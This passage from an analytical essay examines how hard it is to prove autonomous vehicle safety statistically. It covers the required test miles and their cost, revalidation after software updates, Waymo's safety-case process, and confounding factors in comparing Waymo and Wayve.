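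Even a car whose true rate is half the human rate has only a 22% chance of covering the required distance without an event. One event raises the requirement to about 4.7/r miles, and two raise it to about 6.3/r. Human supervision does not make the proof cheaper. *Autonomy 2.0* puts physical testing at $180 an hour, so 260 million miles at 20 miles an hour would cost about $2.3 billion. Each intervention by the test driver would also leave some doubt about what would have happened without it.

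The problem is the same for modular and end-to-end software, because the formula doesn't depend on how the car works. After any software update, the old miles may no longer count. The developer of a modular system can argue that most of the evidence still applies because only one part changed. Waymo's school bus recall is a reason not to rely too much on this argument, which is even harder to make for a single network after retraining. Hawke and colleagues hoped that developers would find quick ways to revalidate a retrained network, but called this "an open question".

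Developers launch before they have statistical proof of safety. Waymo approves each release using simulation, other tests and a written safety case, then uses crash data to check whether its process worked. The time between arriving in a city and opening there therefore includes validation as well as technical improvement, so launch dates alone don't show whether a delay came from slow safety engineering or from technology that scales poorly.

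### Too many changes at once

Between 2020 and 2026, Waymo changed its software, sensors, vehicles and operating areas, and had far more money to spend on each. Any one of these could explain some of its growth. Better sensors can make perception easier in a new city regardless of how the planner is designed. Money pays for more cars and more engineers to prepare each launch. Experience with regulators and depots carries over from one city to the next whether or not the cars use neural networks.

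Waymo also chooses where and when it drives. Its cars stay on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). It can start with a small area and keep the cars off freeways until they are ready, which lowers its crash rate and shortens its launch times. Wayve, by contrast, has driven in hundreds of cities with supervisors. The difference between the two companies' city counts therefore reflects their business strategies as much as their software.

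The fleets could provide a better test. Since August 2026, Waymo passengers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco have been riding in both the new Ojai and the older Jaguar. If Waymo published crashes and requests for help by vehicle type and software release, on the same streets and in the same months, researchers could begin to separate the effect of the hardware from that of the software. They would still need a driverless fleet with a different architecture on those streets to measure the effect of the design.
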